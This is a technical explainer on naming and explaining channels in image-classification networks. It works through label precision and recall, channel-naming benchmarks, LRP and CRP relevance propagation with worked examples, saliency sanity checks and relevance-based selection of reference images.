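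Suppose an investigator has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show something striped. The channel fires on 40 of them, meaning that its activation exceeds some chosen level, and 36 of those 40 are striped. The name "striped" then has two scores:

- Precision is the share of firing photographs that show the concept, 36/40 = 0.90.
- Recall is the share of photographs showing the concept on which the channel fires, 36/100 = 0.36.

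The top nine images all come from the 40 on which the channel fires, so at best they give an estimate of precision. They can't include any of the 64 striped photographs that left the channel inactive. If the set contains 45 striped animals, including all 36 striped photographs on which the channel fires, and the other striped photographs show shirts, flags and awnings, then "striped animal" is the better name. It has the same precision of 0.90 and a higher recall of 0.80, but the top images give no reason to prefer it.

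The top images can also make a narrow name look right. If 18 photographs in the set show zebras and they activate the channel more than any others, the top nine images will all show zebras. As a zebra detector, the channel has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 18/40, or 0.45, because it also fires on 22 photographs without a zebra.

Precision also has to be compared with how common the concept is. A channel that fired at random would have a precision of 0.10 in this set, so 0.90 is well above chance. In a collection where 90% of the photographs were striped, random firing would also give 0.90. Both scores depend on the activation level that counts as firing, so it is worth calculating them at several levels.

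Papers define "precision" and "recall" differently, so it helps to check which definitions a paper uses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps the meanings used here, because it treats the name as a prediction of the activation.

### Separating rival names

A zebra is striped, has roughly parallel lines and is black and white, so zebra photographs alone cannot show which of these features the channel responds to. The investigator needs new images for which the expected activation differs depending on which name is correct.

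| Fresh images | "Striped" | "Parallel lines" | "Black and white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow deckchair fabric | High | High | Low |
| Tigers, with curved and forking stripes | High | Low | Low |
| Power cables against a blue sky | Low | High | Low |
| Pandas | Low | Low | High |

Suppose the channel's average activation is 26 for the deckchairs, 24 for the tigers, 9 for the cables, 3 for the pandas and 2 for a random selection of photographs. Then "black and white" is wrong and "striped" is the best of the three names. But the cables activate the channel more than random photographs do, so "striped" isn't exact. Each row needs several images, since one tiger photograph might activate the channel because of the grass. The images also have to be new. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng warn that testing a name on the same images used to choose it will make it look better than it is.

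Contrasting images can also help choose the name in the first place. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026), from a group that includes developers of SemanticLens, pairs each highly activating image with a lookalike, which is the most similar image by CLIP similarity among those that activate the unit less than average. The method then takes the first image's embedding and subtracts the part it shares with the lookalike's. In one case, nearly all the top images showed spiders, and existing methods produced the names "spider" or "garden spider". The lookalikes showed insects and spiders without webs, and the new method produced "spider web". Pictures of spider webs did activate the unit strongly.

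The subtraction can remove too much. For a unit that responds to elephants, the lookalikes were other animals in similar landscapes. Subtracting them removed most of the information that elephants are animals, and the method returned "elephant tree", which is a plant. At half strength, the subtraction led to "African elephant" instead. On images of skin lesions, whose CLIP embeddings are all similar, the full subtraction did worse than SemanticLens when both used the basic list of diagnoses.

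A third option is to change only one thing in a photograph. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to remove the object that a unit's name refers to. Removing the volcano from a photograph made the activation of a "volcano" unit fall almost to zero, and removing the steam train did the same for a "steam train" unit. This is stronger evidence than a set of separate photographs, because the background stays the same. But the editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves odd traces, which makes it unclear whether a surprising result comes from the name or the edit. For the zebra, an investigator could recolour the stripes brown and cream. If the activation hardly changed, that would rule out "black and white".

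### Benchmarks of channel labels

Researchers can't design test images by hand for thousands of names, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator. It generates a set of pictures from each name and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does. It is about 0.5 for a useless name and 1 for a perfect one. The other score, MAD, is the difference between the two average activations, divided by how much the activations vary across the photographs.

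Kopf and colleagues first tried this on output units. True class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on all four networks, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. The researchers then compared naming methods on 50 units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, and MILAN's from 0.44 to 0.65, often little better than guessing. MILAN may have been at a disadvantage because it often produced phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to depict, but such phrases wouldn't be much use to a person either. INVERT, which picks the dataset label whose images the unit separates best from the rest, scored between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage because it chooses names by AUC. In a ResNet-18, names for lower layers generally scored worse than names for higher ones.

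A name that is too narrow can still get a nearly perfect AUC. Suppose a channel responds equally strongly to 100 striped photographs out of 10,000 and not at all to the rest, so that "striped" is exactly the right name. If 50 of the 100 show zebras, each zebra photograph activates the channel more strongly than 9,900 of the other 9,950 photographs do, and the AUC for "zebra" is about 0.995. The IoU, counted in photographs instead of pixels, falls from 1 for "striped" to 0.5 for "zebra".

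Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this idea into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 measures. They started with units whose correct name they knew or could approximate, and a list of the inputs each name applied to. For the first check, they deleted half the list at random, which makes the name too narrow. For the second, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, which makes the name too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often six of the measures did so, using this section's definitions of precision and recall. The last column shows how well each measure ranked correct names above incorrect ones in a separate test, where 1 is perfect.

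| Measure | Score falls when the name is too narrow | Score falls when the name is too broad | Ranking of correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% of units | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

Only five measures passed both checks: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Both of CoSy's measures failed. Asking raters whether a name fits the top images measures precision, which did worst on names that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues regard the checks as a minimum, so a measure that passes isn't necessarily good. They also argue that any benchmark built on generated images will favour narrow names. A generator asked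 for zebras produces no striped shirts, so its images can't be used to detect that the name "zebra" is too narrow for a channel that also responds to striped shirts.

The ranking of naming methods depends on the measure used. LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, has a language model propose a name for a unit, generates five pictures of the named concept, measures the unit's activation and passes the result back for another attempt, usually ten times. Its average AUC on CoSy was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect, a method that summarises captions of cropped images. LINE chooses names by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy scores names in a similar way, so Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured correlation on real photographs. LINE still came first overall, but Describe-and-Dissect moved from last place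 to second and beat LINE on both networks trained to recognise scenes. *Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) had reported that its names were more than twice as likely as the best competitor's to be selected as the best explanation. Part of the method's low average on CoSy is due to a software bug that affected its scores on vision transformers in the LINE comparison.

Bouanani and colleagues' results for 200 units in each of four models show a similar reversal. When they generated pictures from each name and measured the average activation, their contrastive method scored 14% higher than SemanticLens and 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect, in relative terms. On correlation, an older method, Linear Explanations, came first with 0.28, and the other three scored 0.23 to 0.24. Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, so it suits this measure. Even so, a correlation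 of 0.28 means that the best names account for only a small part of the variation in activation between photographs. The true correlation could be somewhat higher, because the benchmark uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to judge how well each name applies to each photograph, and SigLIP makes mistakes.

For a single channel, an investigator can do without SigLIP by marking by hand which of a few hundred random photographs are striped, then correlating those labels with the channel's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation fails the check for names that are too broad if half of the sample is made up of top images to save work. With that mixed sample, the score fell for only 60% of units when they doubled the list of images marked as showing the concept.

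## Tracing a channel's relevance back to pixels

Once a channel has a name, the investigator can return to the zebra photograph and work out how much the channel contributed to the "zebra" score and which pixels that contribution came from. CRP calculates both with a small change to Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), an older method that passes a class score backwards through a network.

### LRP's basic rule

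Each unit in a network adds up contributions from the layer below. If unit i has activation a_i, and the weight between unit i and unit j above it is w_ij, then unit i contributes

z_ij = a_i · w_ij

Leaving biases aside for now, these contributions add up to z_j, and unit j outputs z_j if it is positive and zero otherwise.

LRP begins once the network has computed its class scores. The score for "zebra" becomes the relevance of the "zebra" output, and every other output gets a relevance of zero. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions. If unit j has relevance R_j, unit i receives

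R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

A unit usually feeds several units in the layer above, so its relevance R_i is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

For any unit j, the fractions z_ij / z_j add up to 1, because z_j is the sum of all the z_ij. Unit j therefore passes on exactly the relevance it received. For a whole layer,

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i z_ij / z_j) = Σ_j R_j

The total relevance is the same in every layer, and the pixels' relevances add up to the class score. Researchers call this property conservation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that it also makes colour images easy to handle, because a pixel's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its red, green and blue values.

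Conservation doesn't show that the division is correct. Giving every pixel an equal share of the score would conserve the total too.

### A worked example

Consider a tiny classifier with four pixels, no biases and one hidden layer. The layer has three channels, "striped", "mane" and "grass", each with a single activation. The score for "zebra" is

2 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 6 + 3 − 1 = 8

where the first number in each product is the channel's activation and the second is its weight. The basic rule gives "striped" a relevance of (6/8) × 8 = 6, and the other two channels get 3 and −1 in the same way.

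The next step divides each channel's relevance among the pixels. The "striped" channel has an activation of 2, to which the four pixels contributed 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first pixel therefore receives (1/2) × 6 = 3 of the channel's relevance. The table gives the full calculation.

| Channel | Activation | Relevance | Pixels' contributions to the activation | Channel heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
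| Striped | 2 | 6 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3, 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Mane | 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| Grass | 2 | −1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Sum (class heatmap) | | 8 | | 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5 |

"Mane" is the most active channel, but "striped" is the most relevant because the classifier gives it three times as much weight. The first and third pixels look the same in the class heatmap, with a relevance of 2.5 each, but the first gets 3 from "striped" and −0.5 from "grass", while the third gets 1.5 from "striped" and 1 from "mane".

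### Keeping only the chosen channel

An ordinary LRP pass mixes the three channel heatmaps together as it reaches the pixels. To keep them apart, CRP adds a mask:

R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j

Here m_j is 1 if unit j belongs to the chosen channel and 0 if it belongs to any other channel in that layer. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, a mask for one channel keeps the relevance of the 196 units in its 14 × 14 grid and sets the relevance of the other 511 channels to zero. In layers without a mask, relevance passes down as usual. Some papers expand CRP differently. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, uses "Conditional Relevance Propagation".

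*From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI* (Samek, 2024), lecture slides by one of CRP's developers, describes the usual order of work. An unmasked pass first finds the channels that matter, then a masked pass for each of these channels produces its heatmap.

The investigator can also keep several channels at once. Achtibat and colleagues say that conditions within one layer work like "or", and conditions in different layers work like "and". In the example, the condition "striped or mane" gives the sum of the two channels' heatmaps, which is 3, 1.5, 2.5 and 2. These values add up to 9, more than the class score, because the mask has removed the evidence that "grass" gave against "zebra".

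An "and" condition traces the relevance that passes through one chosen channel and then another in a lower layer, rather than picking out the pixels where their separate heatmaps overlap. Suppose the network had another layer below, in which a "parallel lines" channel contributed 1.5 of the 2 units of activation in "striped". That channel would receive 4.5 of the 6 units of relevance assigned to "striped". Keeping only "striped" in one layer and "parallel lines" in the layer below would trace just that 4.5. If "parallel lines" also contributed to "grass", the mask on the upper layer would already have removed the relevance reaching it through "grass".

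The class is also a condition, because the pass starts from one output and sets the others to zero. Starting from all the outputs would add up evidence for and against different classes, so the meaning of the sign of a pixel's relevance would be unclear.

By setting conditions in several layers, an investigator can break a complicated channel down into simpler ones. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a VGG-16 channel they named "animal on branch", using a photograph of a bee-eater. Much of the channel's relevance came from lower channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces and colourful feathers. One pass can show how much relevance each channel two layers down received, but not which intermediate channel it came through, so each branch of the diagram needs its own masked pass.

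### Starting from the class score or the activation

A channel heatmap can start from the class score or from the channel's own activation. A heatmap that starts from the class score shows where the channel's pattern contributed to the prediction, while one that starts from the activation shows where the channel detected its pattern, whether or not that affected the prediction. The masks on reference photographs described earlier start from the activation.

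In the worked example, the heatmap that starts from the activation of "grass" is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the one that starts from the score for "zebra" is −0.5, 0, 0, −0.5. The channel responded to grass at the first and fourth pixels, which slightly lowered the score for "zebra". Someone who saw only the first heatmap might conclude that the grass supported the prediction.

The two heatmaps have the same shape here because each channel has only one activation. In a real network, a channel has a grid of activations, and its heatmap is the sum of smaller heatmaps, one for each position in the grid. The choice of class affects the weight of each position, but not how relevance spreads from that position down to the pixels. If stripes on the flank supported "zebra" and stripes on a deckchair in the background did not, a heatmap from the class score could highlight only the flank, while a heatmap from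 the activation would highlight both.

In some networks, this distinction disappears at the last convolutional layer. A ResNet averages each channel of that layer over all positions before it computes the class scores, so every position in a channel has the same weight for a given class. Under the basic rule, the heatmap from the class score is therefore the heatmap from the activation multiplied by a constant, which can change its sign and strength but adds no information about location. VGG-16's fully connected layers have separate weights for different positions, so the two heatmaps can differ by more than a constant factor.

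The class score is usually the right starting point for explaining a prediction. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* starts there when looking for short patterns in DNA. Its heatmaps trace back from the output for one cell type and show which DNA bases contributed to that output through a given unit.

### Rules for deep networks

The basic rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, so that z_j is only 0.1. The rule passes down relevances of 50 and −49. They add up to 1, but they would dominate the heatmap, and a slight change to the photograph could alter them drastically.

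The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j. If ε is 0.4, the denominator is 0.5 and the shares fall to 10 and −9.8. They add up to 0.2, so 0.8 of the relevance is lost. A unit with a z_j of 8 would lose only about 5% of its relevance, so the rule mainly reduces the relevance passed back through units whose evidence is weak or contradictory.

The z-plus rule divides the relevance among the positive contributions only. The alpha-beta rule divides it among the positive and negative contributions separately, then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, where α − β = 1. Z-plus is the special case with α = 1 and β = 0. The flat rule gives every connected unit the same share, regardless of weights and activations. Achtibat and colleagues also use this rule to find a unit's receptive field.

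These rules would divide the score of 8 among the three channels in the worked example as follows. The value of ε is larger than usual to make its effect visible.

| Rule | Striped | Mane | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 6.4 |
| Z-plus | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 10.67 | 5.33 | −8 | 8 |
| Flat | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 |

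The relevance of "grass" ranges from −8 to 2.67, and four of the five rules conserve the total exactly. The order of "striped" and "mane" is more stable, but it disappears under the flat rule.

In practice, researchers use different rules in different parts of a network, and Achtibat and colleagues follow earlier recommendations to do so. Their code builds on the software library Zennit, which has a preset that applies the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer. The epsilon rule keeps evidence against the class in the fully connected layers, where the network makes its final comparison. Z-plus produces smoother heatmaps because it prevents large positive and negative shares from building up from layer to layer.

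Under the basic rule, a pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by a weight, so a pixel with a value of zero receives no relevance. Programs usually shift pixel values so that zero stands for an average colour, which means a medium-grey area could look irrelevant however much the network relied on it. The flat rule avoids this by sharing relevance equally across the small patch under each first-layer filter, but it loses some fine detail.

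*Localizing predictive concepts* uses the basic rule in the output layer and every convolutional layer after the first, partly because that leaves no settings to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices, so anyone who publishes a channel heatmap should state the rule used in each layer.

Another choice is whether to merge each BatchNorm layer into the convolutional layer before it. BatchNorm subtracts a stored average from each channel, divides by a stored measure of spread, and applies a learned multiplier and offset. These numbers stay fixed after training, so they can be merged into the weights and bias of the preceding convolutional filter. Merging doesn't change the network's outputs, but it can change the heatmap.

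Suppose pixel A contributes 4 to a filter's sum and pixel B contributes −6, for a total of −2. BatchNorm then multiplies the total by −1, so the channel's activation is 2. Pixel B raised the activation and pixel A lowered it. But if the program applies z-plus to the original filter, A gets all the relevance, because only its contribution is positive. If BatchNorm is first merged into the filter, the contributions become −4 and 6, and B correctly gets the relevance.

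Vision transformers, a newer design, multiply activations together and rescale them by an amount that depends on the photograph. LRP's basic rule has no obvious way to divide relevance through either step, so researchers have written special rules for both. Samek warns that the details of how LRP redistributes relevance matter, and that adapting it to a completely new design is difficult.

### When the channel heatmaps don't add up

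In the worked example, the channel heatmaps add up exactly to the class heatmap, and the values in each channel heatmap add up to that channel's relevance. In real networks, the second equality often fails, and the first sometimes does too.

Biases are the most common reason a heatmap doesn't add up to its channel's relevance. Suppose the pixels contributed 2.5 to "striped" and a bias of −0.5 brought the activation down to 2. The channel's relevance is still 6, but the pixels now receive (2.5/2) × 6 = 7.5, and the bias receives −1.5. Since no pixel corresponds to the bias, the heatmap adds up to 7.5 instead of 6. A positive bias would lower the total instead. The epsilon rule also removes relevance, as the table shows. It is therefore better to read a channel's relevance at its own layer than to add up its heatmap.

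Despite these losses, the channel heatmaps still add up to the class heatmap, as long as all the relevance passes through the layer with the mask. Each channel's relevance undergoes the same losses in the lower layers whether the program traces it alone or with the others.

Skip connections break that equality. Each block in a ResNet adds its input, unchanged, to the output of its convolutional layers, so LRP divides the relevance between these two routes as it works backwards. If a block receives 8 units of relevance and 5 take the skip connection, only 3 pass through the convolutional layers. The channel heatmaps for one of those layers can then account for at most 3 of the 8 units. The program also has to block the skip connection during a masked pass, or each channel heatmap will include relevance that never went through the channel. Choosing a layer after the addition, where the two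 routes have joined, avoids these problems.

### Other ways to measure a channel's contribution

The simplest alternative to LRP for scoring each channel is gradient times activation, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses. In the worked example, it gives 6, 3 and −1, the same scores as LRP's basic rule.

This isn't a coincidence. Write g_j for the rate at which the class score rises with unit j's activation, and suppose that R_j = a_j · g_j. For an active unit, a_j equals z_j, so the basic rule passes down

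(a_i w_ij / z_j) · z_j · g_j = a_i · w_ij · g_j

Adding this up over all the active units that unit i feeds gives a_i times the rate at which the score rises with a_i. The equality holds at the output, where the rate is 1, so it holds in every layer below. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains that LRP's basic rule amounts to gradient times input in networks made only of linear layers, max-pooling and units that replace negative values with zero. In such networks, LRP differs from gradient times input only when it uses other rules.

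The equality also means that the basic rule shares a weakness of gradients, which describe only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score rises by 6 for each unit of stripe activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays level. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so both gradient times activation and the basic rule assign the stripe channel zero relevance, although the score would be 6 lower without stripes. The basic rule assigns the whole 6 to the bias that stops the score from rising further.

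Internal influence and conductance deal with this by following the network as an image gradually changes from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the real photograph. Integrated Gradients, a method for class heatmaps, uses the same path. Internal influence averages the gradient along the way. If the stripe activation rises steadily from 0 to 2, the gradient is 6 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 3. This is a rate and not a share of the score. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the channel's activation and adds up the results:

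Conductance of unit j = ∫ (∂f/∂a_j) · (da_j/dt) dt

where f is the class score and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In this case, conductance is 6. Across a whole layer that all the information passes through, the conductances add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline. The calculation also splits naturally by pixel, so it can produce a channel heatmap.

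Conductance works better when the score has levelled off, and none of its total is lost to biases. But it needs gradients at many points along the path, whereas LRP needs one backward pass. Conductance also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, for example, a zebra's black stripes already match the pixels that represent the zebra's absence. The half-faded images along the path may also be unlike anything the network saw in training.

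### Running times

Achtibat and colleagues timed their code on a VGG-16 with BatchNorm, using the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set and two graphics cards.

| Task | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | Titan RTX |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reference images for all 13 convolutional layers | 27 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Prepare masks and crops for them | 50 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Find the most relevant channels for one photograph and make their heatmaps | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
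| Make heatmaps for all 512 channels in one layer | 11.6 seconds | 8 seconds |

The first two tasks need to be done only once per model. The last takes about 16 to 23 milliseconds per channel, and an investigator rarely needs all 512 heatmaps. Both cards are now old, and Achtibat and colleagues note that they had not fully optimised the code.

LRP is still faster than methods that repeatedly alter the photograph. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), from Fraunhofer HHI and several other institutes, timed class heatmaps for a vision transformer. Two versions of LRP took 0.08 and 0.10 seconds per image. KernelSHAP, which hides different combinations of image regions and measures the effect on the score, took 6.71 seconds.

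### Whether the heatmaps depend on the whole network

A heatmap that highlights a zebra's outline may not reflect what the network has learned, because an edge detector would highlight the outline too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and made a new heatmap after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they trained a network on photographs with shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

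Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser class heatmap, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised much of the network.

They didn't test LRP, but they did test gradient times input, which gives the same result as LRP's basic rule in the networks described above. A bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the pixel values reproduces the photograph's structure in the heatmap. However, the signs of the pixels' relevances became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. A heatmap that doesn't distinguish positive from negative relevance would hide this change. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) later reported that LRP heatmaps of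 a VGG-16 also showed a bird after several blocks of randomisation.

Sixt and colleagues explained why some LRP rules are particularly prone to this. Under z-plus, every share is positive or zero, and repeatedly dividing relevance into positive shares makes the results from different starting points more alike. Suppose that in each layer, unit A passes 70% of its relevance to the lower unit on the left and 30% to the one on the right, while unit B passes on 40% and 60%. After one layer, the left unit holds 70% of the relevance that started in A and 40% of the relevance that started in B. After two identical layers, the figures are 61% and 52%. After five, they differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, so the pattern at the bottom depends very little on where the relevance started.

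Negative shares can prevent this. If A passed on 150% and −50%, and B passed on −50% and 150%, the difference would double with every layer. This also helps explain why heatmaps made with the basic rule are noisy.

Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such positive divisions converge to a single pattern under fairly general conditions, and measured the effect on 200 images. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus heatmaps of a VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. The methods that converged gave almost the same heatmap for the correct class as for a random one. The alpha-beta rule with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1 also converged. The basic rule and DeepLIFT did not. DeepLIFT is a related method that measures contributions relative to a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other.

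They also tested a combination close to the one researchers often use with CRP, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the heatmap mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the finer details within each region stayed much the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination didn't solve the problem.

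Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend methods such as LRP in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped develop LRP, including Sebastian Lapuschkin, who published the original LRP paper under the name Bach. They accept that an explanation should change when a network's weights change, but argue that the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods.

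One argument against these tests is that a method that produced random dots would score extremely well. The score is better when two heatmaps are less similar, and two unrelated patterns of noise are about as dissimilar as heatmaps get. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, nothing above them can, so the lake should stay irrelevant whatever happens to the upper weights. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose ten channels have activations at least ten times as large as those of ten others. According to a theorem in the paper, if random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the chance that the weaker group outweighs it is at most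 about 3%. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. When they randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. The LRP heatmap barely changed because most of the relevance had taken the skip connection, and a method that reported a drastic change would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation results with a test that blurs the most relevant regions of a photograph and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better on this test than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They admit that the blurring test is imperfect too, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike those the network trained on.

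Binder and colleagues' reply is persuasive against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when weights are randomized, but less so against Sixt and colleagues' comparison of classes, which involves no random weights. The scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" come from the same trained network and have different evidence for and against them, so nearly identical heatmaps can't explain both correctly. Binder and colleagues mostly defend versions of LRP that keep some negative relevance, and their results don't answer the criticism of using z-plus throughout a network.

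Later work has supported parts of both positions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and presents tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that heatmaps from methods like these represent the information a network used, and that people misread them as scores for each pixel's importance.

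*Playing the Network Backward* measured the routes that relevance takes through a network as well as the final heatmap. Randomising a network made the routes as different from the originals as those of a fully random network, but the heatmaps kept some of their structure. For the epsilon rule on a fully randomised VGG-16, the rank correlation with the original heatmap was still 0.34. So the backward calculation depends on the learned weights, but much of that dependence is lost when the result is turned into a heatmap. The paper states that the heatmaps still fail the randomisation test. It also found that LRP rules did best on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in a test that removed the most relevant pixels first and measured how far the prediction fell.

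### Consequences for channel heatmaps

These studies tested class heatmaps, but CRP uses the same backward pass, so it can have the same problems. The layers above CRP's mask determine how much relevance the chosen channel receives and at which positions, while the layers below determine which pixels that relevance reaches.

For a channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the only layers with weights above the mask are the fully connected ones. With the epsilon rule in those layers, the channel's relevance can differ greatly between "zebra" and "horse", so convergence is not a concern for the ranking of channels. But if all twelve convolutional layers below use z-plus, two channels that are relevant at the same positions could produce very similar heatmaps. The heatmap would still show roughly which part of the zebra was involved, but crisp outlines of individual stripes might appear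 for any channel relevant there.

Relevance from a channel in an early layer has only a few layers left to pass through before it reaches the pixels, so the fine detail depends more on the channel than it does for a channel in a late layer. But relevance has already passed through many convolutional layers to reach the early channel, and under z-plus the ranking of channels may therefore depend less on the class than it should.

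In Achtibat and colleagues' published examples, the heatmaps for different channels often highlight different parts of an animal. The convergence is therefore not complete, but much of the difference between heatmaps could come from where the channels are active. To check, an investigator can move the relevance to another channel that is active at the same positions, keeping the amounts unchanged, and rerun the rest of the pass. If the heatmap hardly changes, its fine detail isn't specific to the first channel and shouldn't count as evidence that the channel detected stripes. Binder and colleagues' argument applies here too, because a blank patch of sky ought to stay irrelevant for both channels. The comparison should therefore concentrate on the textured parts of the photograph and keep the signs of the relevances.

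## Choosing reference images by relevance instead of activation

A search by activation finds the photographs that activate a channel most strongly, whether or not the network used the response. Once investigators can calculate relevance, they can use it instead of activation as the score in the same search. Achtibat and colleagues call this relevance maximisation, or RelMax.

### The ranking

For each photograph x, the program runs the network forward, picks a class y, and passes the score for y back to the channel's layer. It then adds up the relevance at every position p in the channel's grid:

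T(x) = Σ_p R_p(x | y)

The rest of the search works as it does for activation, and the investigator can again use the maximum over the positions instead of the sum. One backward pass gives the relevance of every channel for one class, so the search needs one backward pass per photograph in addition to the forward pass.

Relevance can be computed for the true class, the class the network predicted, or any other. The choice matters most when the network is wrong. If it labels a zebra "horse", the relevance for "horse" shows which channels supported the mistake, while the relevance for "zebra" shows what evidence there was for the right answer. To describe a channel in general, Achtibat and colleagues use each photograph's true class.

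Ranking images by activation doesn't take any class into account. The investigator can restrict the search to photographs labelled "zebra", but those also show grass, fences and sky. A channel might be responding to the fence, or its activation might lower the "zebra" score.

### Strong activation with no relevance

Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the difference with two channels that feed one unit in the next layer. The unit gives one channel a positive weight and the other a negative weight, and outputs zero if the total is negative.

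Suppose, for example, that the unit computes "stripes" minus "fabric", so that it responds to stripes on anything but cloth. A deckchair produces activations of 10 for "stripes" and 12 for "fabric". The total is −2, so the unit outputs zero and passes no relevance to either channel. A zebra produces 4 and 1, so the unit outputs 3. If the unit's relevance is also 3, LRP's basic rule assigns a relevance of (4/3) × 3 = 4 to "stripes" and −1 to "fabric". Although the deckchair activates "stripes" more than twice as strongly as the zebra does, only the zebra's stripes contribute to the unit's output.

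A real channel feeds many units, and its relevance is zero only if all of them are inactive or their shares cancel out. A channel with zero relevance can still have an effect. Without the "fabric" channel, the unit would have output 10 for the deckchair instead of zero, but LRP gives "fabric" no relevance for suppressing the unit. Relevance maximisation therefore tends to miss photographs in which a channel matters mostly by keeping other units inactive.

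Achtibat and colleagues measured how closely activation and relevance are related in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. Across units at different positions in one channel, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.111. For a single strongly activating unit, compared across photographs, the correlation was 0.547. The higher figure matters more for choosing images, because a ranking compares photographs, not positions. A correlation of 0.547 means that a linear relationship with activation accounts for about 30% of the variation in relevance. These examples come from one network, so they show that the two measures can diverge but not how far they usually do.

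Achtibat and colleagues also compared the activation and relevance sets across all the convolutional layers of VGG-16. When they ranked photographs by sums, the average overlap was below 0.3. In early layers, though, a low overlap does not necessarily mean that the two sets show different patterns.

### Channels whose two sets differ

The photographs that most activate channel 361, in the tenth convolutional layer of a VGG-16 with BatchNorm, show things like spiders' webs and whiskers, so the channel seems to detect thin white lines. The photographs in which it has the highest relevance mostly show written characters, including watermarks. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that activation shows the general pattern a channel detects, while relevance shows the specific use the model makes of it.

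"Written characters" would still be a poor name for the channel. Achtibat and colleagues report that the network also uses it to recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. "Thin white lines" covers all of these uses, so the activation set led to the better name. The relevance set showed that lettering was affecting predictions, which the name doesn't convey.

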